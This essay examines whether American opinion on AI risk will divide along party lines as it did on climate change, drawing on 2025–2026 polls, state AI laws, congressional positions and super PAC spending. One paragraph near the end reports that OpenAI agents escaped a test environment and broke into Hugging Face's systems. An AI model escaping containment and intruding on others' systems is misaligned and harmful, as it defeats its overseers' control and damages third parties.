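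Karol found that US senators from the same state but different parties vote very differently on the environment, so local industry does not fully explain the split even within the United States. Fossil fuel dependence probably makes a split more likely, but it also requires parties to take opposite sides.

AI Impacts discusses a 2021 Pew survey that asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived to help reduce the effects of climate change. The gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the United States as in any other country, and seven countries had no significant gap. Those seven included France and South Korea, where people see strong conflict between political parties. Across the 14 countries with data on both, perceived party conflict was not correlated with the size of the climate gap, which suggests that general hostility between parties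 does not automatically divide people over climate change.

### Comparing the conditions

The next table compares the American cases on four conditions that might explain why a warning divides people. Several of the ratings are matters of judgment.

| Case | Who raised the alarm first | Cost to a concentrated industry | Fit of the remedy with Republican ideology | Visibility to voters | Did people divide? |
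|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Scientists, then prominent Democrats | Very high | Poor | High | Yes |
| Ozone depletion | Scientists | Moderate, with substitutes coming | Poor | Moderate | Not in the Senate |
| HPV vaccine | Health officials and the manufacturer | None | Poor, if compulsory | High | Yes |
| Hepatitis B vaccine, 1990s | Health officials | None | Poor, if compulsory | Low | Little sign of it |
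| Hepatitis B vaccine, 2025 | The health secretary in a Republican administration, about the vaccine | None | Poor, if compulsory | High | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | Scientists and regulators | Potentially high | Poor | Low | Not by 2010 |
| Genetically modified food | Campaigners and some scientists | High | Poor | Moderate | Not by 2010 |
| COVID-19 | Health officials | High, but spread widely | Poor | Very high | Yes, within months |

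All of these warnings fit poorly with Republican ideology, including those that did not divide the public, so a poor fit may be necessary for division but cannot be sufficient. Cost to industry does not explain the division well, since people divided over two vaccines that threatened no industry but not over genetically modified food. Scientists or health officials raised most of the alarms, so their involvement does little to explain why only some warnings divided people.

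An issue's visibility best matches whether warnings about it divided the public. However, quarrels between politicians attract news coverage, so an issue may become visible because people are already divided. The best explanation may be that an unwelcome remedy makes an issue easy to dispute, and prominent politicians then start the dispute in public.

Eight cases cannot establish this. If someone labelled each case "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, the labels would match the outcome in at least seven cases about 3.5% of the time. Someone who tried 20 conditions assigned this way would have about an even chance of finding at least one that fitted that well. The cases are also not independent, because two involve the same vaccine and the pandemic probably affected how people see that vaccine now. The outcomes were also known before anyone chose the conditions. A fairer test would be to rate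 an issue before the parties take sides and then see whether the public divides. Researchers could still try this with some AI risks.

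## What polls show about party and AI risk

Americans of both parties say they worry about artificial intelligence, but the party gap depends on the question. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the gap ranges from 1 point, on whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI, to 65 points, on whether Kamala Harris would have regulated it better than Donald Trump. Gaps on questions about AI's speed, dangers and regulation fall in between.

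### General concern

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. According to Tech Brew (2025), Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say "more concerned" in 2021 and 2023. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats gave that answer.

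The Republican share fell by 9 points after 2023, possibly in part because of Trump's support for the industry. The Democratic share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Three quarters of that rise came while Joe Biden was president, so a reaction against Trump cannot explain most of it. The national figure barely moved afterwards and was 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

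On other broad questions, Democrats are now more negative about AI than Republicans are. In an April Fox News poll (2026), 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

The party gap on jobs varies a lot with small differences in the question. In May 2026, 78% of liberals and 56% of conservatives told CBS News (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. But the parties hardly differed when Gallup asked workers how likely their own job was to disappear within five years because of technology or AI. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1%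 of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely. People can worry about something they think is unlikely, so a party gap in worry does not necessarily mean a gap in expectations.

### The speed of development

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The parties agreed much more about keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults, including most in each party, said it was extremely or very important for the government to do this.

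A YouGov poll (2026) less than four months earlier had found a far smaller gap on speed, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. The national figures were almost identical, at 65% in the YouGov poll and 64% in the AP-NORC poll.

Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer. By September the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Trump was dismissing the idea, so the elite-cue explanation would predict a Republican shift. However, the two polls drew their samples differently and may have classified independents who lean towards a party differently. At most 6% of Republicans in the YouGov poll were unsure, so the difference cannot be explained by AP-NORC giving people less opportunity to say they were unsure. Only a repeat of either poll could show whether the gap grew.

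### Whether AI could destroy humanity

The best recent evidence on how views of AI catastrophe differ by party is an online poll that Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% of the 2,064 adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of 2024 Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters. With perhaps 700 voters on each side, that 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points. The 63% includes the 17% of the whole sample who thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) notes that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to give that answer.

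An earlier poll found a similar gap. In April 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told University of Massachusetts Amherst researchers that AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

Only one of the rival polls offers a trend, and it points to a widening gap between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. The gap changed by 20 points, well outside the margin of error, which would be about 11 points even if each poll had included only 300 liberals and 300 conservatives. Nearly all the movement was among liberals, just as nearly all the movement on climate change since 2010 has been among Democrats. Trump may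 still have influenced conservatives, if his dismissals offset alarming news that would otherwise have worried them more.

These questions do not all measure the same belief. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Someone worried about a 1% chance of extinction could give the same answer as someone who expects it.

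National results vary accordingly:

- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.
- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction because of AI was likely.
- In the YouGov poll on speed, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed.

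Few people treat the danger as a political priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list.

The parties differ somewhat more over what to do. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause development, while 28% and 40% respectively wanted to continue for its benefits. So at least 16% of Trump voters saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but did not back a pause. Competition with China is probably part of the reason. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that many people, especially Trump voters, also prioritize keeping the lead over other countries. By September, most Trump voters had not come to doubt the danger, though solution aversion would lead people who dislike a pause to do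 so.

Advocacy groups have published higher figures for a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 30% chose to stop until someone can evaluate safety, but that poll also offered the option of slowing down, which 47% chose. The difference may be due more to the answers offered than to who paid for the poll. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, breaks its results down by party. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) includes 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so, once weighting is taken into account, a party gap of less than about 10 points could be due to chance.

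### Regulation and trust

Majorities of both parties want more AI regulation, but the parties differ more on regulation than on AI's danger. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults, most of whom took both. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, the figures were 80% and 58%.

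ScienceBlog says the parties agree on this "in roughly equal measure" and misleadingly contrasts AI with issues on which the gap is 65 to 76 points. A 24-point gap is not small, and the larger figures come from a different question, which asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump. The parties were also far apart on AI when asked that question. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have been better at regulating AI. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight subjects tested, but only 1 point smaller than the gap on prescription drug costs. AI did stand out in that 24% of adults thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same, compared with 7% on immigration.

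Few respondents can have known much about what Harris would have done on AI, so most were probably answering from their general opinion of the two politicians. That opinion may also affect the simpler question, because "the government" in 2026 means Trump's government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that confidence changed sharply with the presidency.

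| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

Democrats' loss of confidence in the government is weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. The change in views of companies is better evidence, because an election did not change who runs them. The parties agreed about the companies in 2024 and were 12 points apart two years later.

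The partisan gap varies by company. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios reports a gap of only 1 point for Anthropic, which had quarrelled publicly with the Trump administration. People apparently do not see AI companies as a single group on one party's side.

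Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on the issue and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. The April Fox News poll had Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, also within the margin. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters said their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten said neither would. Voters who trust neither party on AI have less reason to take cues from one.

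Democrats and Republicans have both become more opposed to having data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, near them. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Party cues may matter less on this issue because neighbours of a data centre share its noise and its effect on electricity bills whatever their party.

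### Comparison with climate change in 2001

The table compares the partisan gaps on AI with those on two climate questions that Gallup asked in 2001. The Politico figures are for Harris and Trump voters instead of Democrats and Republicans.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
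| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AI will threaten humanity's future (Eichen and colleagues) | April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 points |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (The Express Tribune) | September 2026 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| *Effects of global warming have begun* | 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| Pause AI development (The Express Tribune) | September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
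| *Humans are the main cause of warming* | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| Too little regulation of AI (Annenberg) | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| AI is developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders) | September 2026 | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |

If the AP-NORC figure is right, the parties are already further apart on AI's speed than they were in 2001 on whether warming had begun. But whether warming has begun is a question of fact, while "too fast" is a judgment about what ought to happen, so two people who agree on every fact about AI could answer differently. The questions about AI destroying humanity are closer to factual, though they concern a future event that nobody can yet measure, and the party gaps on them are slightly smaller than the climate gap of 2001.

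In YouGov's polling, liberals and conservatives are now 17 points apart on concern about AI ending humanity. This is roughly comparable to 2001, when they were 18 points apart on whether the effects of warming had begun. The climate gap then grew to 44 points in nine years. Opinion on AI won't necessarily follow the same path, and a 17-point gap is less remarkable today, when Democrats and Republicans disagree about more subjects than they did in 2001.

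All of these polls predate the elections of November 2026. They cannot show whether the campaign pushed the parties further apart.

### Worldview, knowledge and the effect of warnings

The website Clearer Thinking surveyed Americans about 16 possible concerns over AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. All the personal characteristics in the analysis together explained 8% of the variation in concern about AI. In the 2010 survey by Kahan and colleagues, party and ideology alone explained 24% of the variation in concern about climate change.

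That is good evidence that AI concern was not yet part of a political identity, but it is somewhat dated. Travis M., in the technical version of the study, dates the survey to October 2025, before most of the events that seem to have shifted liberals' views. The study also measured political alignment rather than using Kahan's worldview scales. Hierarchical individualists might dismiss warnings about AI as a threat to industry, or take them seriously because they see AI as a threat to order, and a single left–right measure could miss that split.

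The evidence on knowledge is weaker still, because it relies on what people say about themselves. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 in which 36% of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In an earlier YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, however, only 29% of frequent users expected AI's general effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users. Frequent users may find AI helpful and, for the same reason, believe that it could become dangerously capable.

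None of these figures shows whether the party gap is wider among people who know more, as it was on climate change. To find out, researchers would need to test people's knowledge of how AI works and compare Democrats with Republicans at each level. Using AI does not seem to have become a sign of party loyalty. Bloom and Makridis found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used it at work every week in late 2025, but the difference disappeared once they compared people with similar education, industries and occupations.

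Polls also only partly show how people receive warnings about AI. In the Politico poll, about half of adults thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in these leaders. A warning that seems to go against the speaker's interests can persuade even distrustful listeners, but probably not those who think talk of doom helps sell AI.

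An experiment would have to vary the warning or the person giving it. YouGov's poll included one of the conditions such an experiment would need. It asked people whether they agreed with several statements about AI without naming the speakers, who included Pope Leo XIV and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the claim about superintelligence killing everyone. People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with his statements at similar rates. If a random half of the sample had seen the speakers' names, the poll would also have shown whether naming a speaker divides people who otherwise agree with the statement. Attributing the superintelligence warning to a Democrat for some people and a Republican for others would test party cues in the same way.

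## Parties, money and advocacy on AI risk

Politicians took sides on climate change before most voters did, so the actions of politicians, companies and campaigners on AI may reveal a coming split among voters earlier than polls can.

### How early agreement on AI narrowed

State legislatures began to regulate AI in 2019, often with votes from both parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), three political scientists ask why agreement came easily at first and then became rarer. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied the debates over laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan:

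- How legislators define the problem. Secrecy about how software works troubles both parties, while talk of racial bias sends each party back to its usual position.
- Which policy tool they choose. A duty to inform people divides them less than a reporting requirement or a larger role for government.
- Who takes part. Business lobbyists and civil rights groups bring a familiar fight with them, but legislators of both parties will listen to academics on specific questions.
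- Which established area of policy the issue joins. Insurance and policing come with party positions attached.

| Law | What it did | What the debate turned on | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the software that rates defendants' risk before trial | Transparency, after the sponsor dropped a test for bias | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers notify applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviewed video interviews | Privacy and notice | Both parties in favour |
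| Illinois, 2021 | Made some of these employers report applicants' race | Bias, and the burden on small businesses | A small block of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing software and report the results | Discrimination, with insurers against civil rights groups | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Accuracy and bias, with six academics in favour | Republicans divided |

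In Idaho, the bail industry helped draft the bill because this kind of software helps courts release defendants without bail. An industry threatened by AI was therefore asking Republicans to regulate AI.

In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, and 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so a gap of less than about 17 points could be due to chance. The survey is therefore good evidence that the parties disagreed where the gaps were large, but not that they agreed on everything else.

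Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it cost businesses little and implied approval of their use of AI, while Democrats could accept it as a first step towards stricter rules. On this account, agreement became rarer as legislators took up the stricter rules, developers' lobbying became better organised, and AI became tied to subjects the parties already disagreed on.

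That last part of the argument goes beyond the study's data, which end in 2022 and cover only bills that passed, none of which dealt with catastrophe. Still, it fits the history of climate policy well. Republican senators accepted the 1992 climate convention, which had no binding targets, and then opposed the energy tax and the Kyoto treaty.

### Party positions in December 2026

Donald Trump has given Republicans a strong cue against slowing AI down. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had called for a slower pace, he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). He also cites rivalry with China, saying "Whoever wins AI wins." Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies they were free to slow themselves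 down.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and AI companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Like the 1992 climate convention, the accord is evidence of what Republicans will accept when commitments are voluntary, but only weak evidence of whether they would accept binding rules.

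Some Republicans want to go further. Basu reports that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is investigating AI's "existential risk", and that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed that developers install an emergency shutdown mechanism, but the Senate blocked his bill in September, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

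Republicans also helped to defeat a ban on state AI laws. Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill originally included a ten-year moratorium on these laws. According to Eichen and colleagues, it would have denied states that regulated AI a share of $500 million in federal funding. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. The count probably overstates how much senators agreed, because few had a reason to defend a provision that was certain to lose. Some opponents may also have cared more about states' rights than about AI.

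Democrats are generally more worried but disagree about the remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Others prefer milder measures. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan plans bills on independent testing and legal liability, while Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, has made electricity costs from data centres a priority.

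Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so any binding law he opposes will need many Republican votes. Committee chairs won't need Republican votes to compel company executives to testify.

The best measure of how far politicians have divided is a scorecard that rates every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) on votes and public statements. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Similar averages can hide deep splits inside each party, and the article's arithmetic is sometimes wrong (it gives two senators out of five as 60%). But if the ratings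 are roughly right, Congress had not divided over AI safety by autumn 2026 the way it had long since divided over the climate.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated the industry's spending. One, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has received substantial support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic's donations went to an associated nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections, while the company's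 chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). More than two fifths of primary spending by the Leading the Future and Public First networks went to a single Democratic contest in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

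The AI industry's network, Leading the Future, and the AI safety network, Public First, each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. In a Florida House race, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 supporting the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, while Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 supporting his Republican opponent. Fossil fuel donors already leaned Republican in 1990, before the main fights over climate policy. The AI industry has not yet sided with one party in this way, perhaps because it hopes to influence both.

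*Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that politicians in both parties are afraid to oppose the industry because of this money. The election results gave them less reason to be afraid. The most the industry spent on a candidate in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. Republicans did badly everywhere that year, so these losses tell us little about voters' views of AI safety.

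Voters probably heard much more about data centres than about rogue AI. According to Newsweek, Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, nearly twice what all the AI super PACs spent. These advertisements linked AI to electricity bills and corruption, issues on which Democrats were already attacking Trump. By the reasoning of Jacobson and colleagues, such links make an issue partisan. Republicans who learn to see criticism of data centres as a Democratic attack may come to see warnings about AI safety the same way.

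### Party labels on AI policy

An experiment could test this by attributing the same AI policy to different parties, as Van Boven and his co-authors did with a carbon tax. Such experiments on AI are hard to find. The closest is a trial that Wang registered in August, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (2026). Participants first say what consequences they expect AI to have. A random third then reflect on an economic group they belong to, another third on a cultural group, and the rest skip this step. Everyone then answers questions about AI policies and divides $100 among four organisations that deal with problems such as inequality or discrimination.

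The trial had no published results when Wang last updated the registration in September. The registration does not mention parties or catastrophe. With 600 to 800 participants, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more between identity groups. The geoengineering story shifted hierarchical individualists by about a third of that amount.

Politicians are also supplying party labels. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee called her proposal for federal AI rules the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, according to a brief from the Institute for Family Studies (2026). If Republicans follow their own leaders, such a name could make regulation more appealing to them. It could also put Democrats off. Researchers could test both possibilities by describing the bill with its title to some people and without it to others.

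### AI and climate, condition by condition

| Condition | Climate change in the 1990s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry with much to lose | Yes | Yes |
| Main remedies | Emission limits and energy taxes | Compulsory testing, liability, shutdown powers or a pause |
| What industry leaders said in public | Mostly that the danger was uncertain | Several warn of the danger themselves |
| Best-known politician giving the warning | Al Gore, a Democratic vice president | Nobody of comparable prominence |
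| Splits inside the parties | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign competition | Kyoto exempted developing countries | China might overtake a slower America |
| Speed of feedback | Decades | Months for small incidents |

AI resembles climate change most closely in its economics and its remedies. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the November election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. People who dislike regulation have the same reason to dislike the proposed remedies for AI risk as those for global warming. Solution aversion would lead some of these people to doubt the danger.

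The clearest difference from the climate debate is in what industry leaders say in public. Exxon's executives questioned dangers that their own scientists had described, whereas Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have called for slower AI development. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

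But Trump's allies in Silicon Valley think the leading companies want regulation to protect them from competitors, and anyone who believes this will learn little from the warning. OpenAI's leaders also give mixed signals, since Altman supports a slowdown while Brockman funds the campaign for light regulation. Sceptics can therefore use arguments from one part of the AI industry against another, which was harder in climate politics because the fossil fuel industry's money and public statements mostly pointed the same way.

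Both parties are split internally over AI risk, but they were once split over climate too. Coal-state Democrats fought emission limits, and the Republican presidential nominee supported cap and trade as late as 2008. The splits over AI are therefore less reassuring than they appear, since they may only show that the parties have not finished sorting into opposing sides.

The argument about rivalry with China also has a precedent in climate policy, the Senate's 1997 objection to any treaty that exempted developing countries. The argument is stronger for AI, because many people think that losing the race would be dangerous. Republicans can also use it to oppose a slowdown without denying that AI is risky. Opponents of cap and trade in 2009 could similarly object to its costs without denying the science, but many came to doubt the science as well. Trump already combines the China argument with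 doubt about the risks. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes him as treating AI mainly as a contest with China.

Feedback comes much faster for AI than for the climate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Giella describes two bipartisan bills that followed. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed that developers of the most powerful systems be able to shut them down. Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed national standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents.

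People can still disagree when feedback is fast, as they did over COVID-19. They also have to agree about what happened. When outages hit Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, a former Pentagon official treated them as a sign of worse to come, while the administration said they were unconnected and nobody had attacked the systems. A contained break-in is also only indirect evidence about a tail risk. People who expect AI to destroy humanity may see it as an early symptom, while others may see a software fault that engineers fixed.

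The comparison across issues suggested that an unwelcome remedy makes a warning easy to dispute, and that prominent politicians then start the dispute. Warnings about AI already come with an unwelcome remedy, and party leaders could begin fighting over them publicly in 2027 if Democrats pass a binding safety bill and Trump vetoes it. Republicans who have barely thought about AI risk would then learn which side their president is on. Vetoing a bill with many Republican sponsors would probably divide voters less.

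### Advice to advocates, and the disagreement over it

Heninger blames the partisan split over the environment on avoidable choices, and he compares the AI safety movement to climate campaigning in the 1980s. His main advice is to form alliances in both parties, including with congressional staff and analysts at both conservative and liberal think tanks. He also urges advocates to keep trying after one party begins to turn against them, to avoid badly designed bills that give opponents an easy victory, and to keep claims about the danger separate from opinions about what to do. He warns against relying too much on one movement's history.

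He also recommends local issues, because they often produce alliances that cross party lines. Votes on data centres partly support this claim. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which could hardly have happened without many Republican votes. In Congress, though, data centres are the one AI subject on which the parties clearly differ, so a local alliance may not survive once national campaigns take up the issue.

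Heninger also recommends staying out of unrelated causes, which is the subject of the LessWrong essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*. It gives the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit the Earth and then spends her spare time campaigning about zoning. People would reasonably wonder how seriously she took the asteroid. The essay accepts that advocates must take positions on computing power, treaties and liability, but calls their opinions on housing or the Middle East "hobby politics", which loses them the trust of people who disagree. It proposes that safety organisations remain formally nonpartisan and cultivate champions on both left and right, and that their public representatives keep other causes to themselves.

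According to the essay, activists' support for other left-wing causes confirmed Republicans' suspicion that climate policy was part of a broader left-wing agenda. This is plausible but unproven, because none of the climate studies isolates that effect. Green groups' endorsements of Democratic presidential candidates may have mattered more. Following the essay's advice has little downside, however, so it does not need strong evidence.

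A commenter on the essay objects to any attempt to win over the right, arguing that the left already wants to restrict AI while the right offers nothing comparable, since "beat China" is a reason to race. The commenter adds that safety-minded people who kept their distance from the left joined AI companies and helped them compete, and that if these people had joined the left instead, they would have been warier of commercial motives and could have fought the industry from outside.

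The essay's author replies that much of the left considers AI a scam or worries mainly about harms such as deepfakes, so it does not believe AI could be catastrophic. The author also names Republicans who have voiced concern, including Hawley, Blackburn and Florida governor Ron DeSantis, and notes that Republicans will hold the presidency until at least 2028.

Since then, the Democratic victory in Congress has strengthened each side's case. Advocates can now get hearings and investigations from Democrats alone, but not a federal law that Trump opposes. Jacobson and colleagues found that the mildest measures were the most likely to win votes from both parties. A bipartisan alliance might pass incident reporting or a shutdown requirement, but advocates who expect a catastrophe within a few years may consider these far too weak. Those who think only a pause would be enough have more reason to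 rely on the left, though they would probably have to wait for a president willing to sign it into law.
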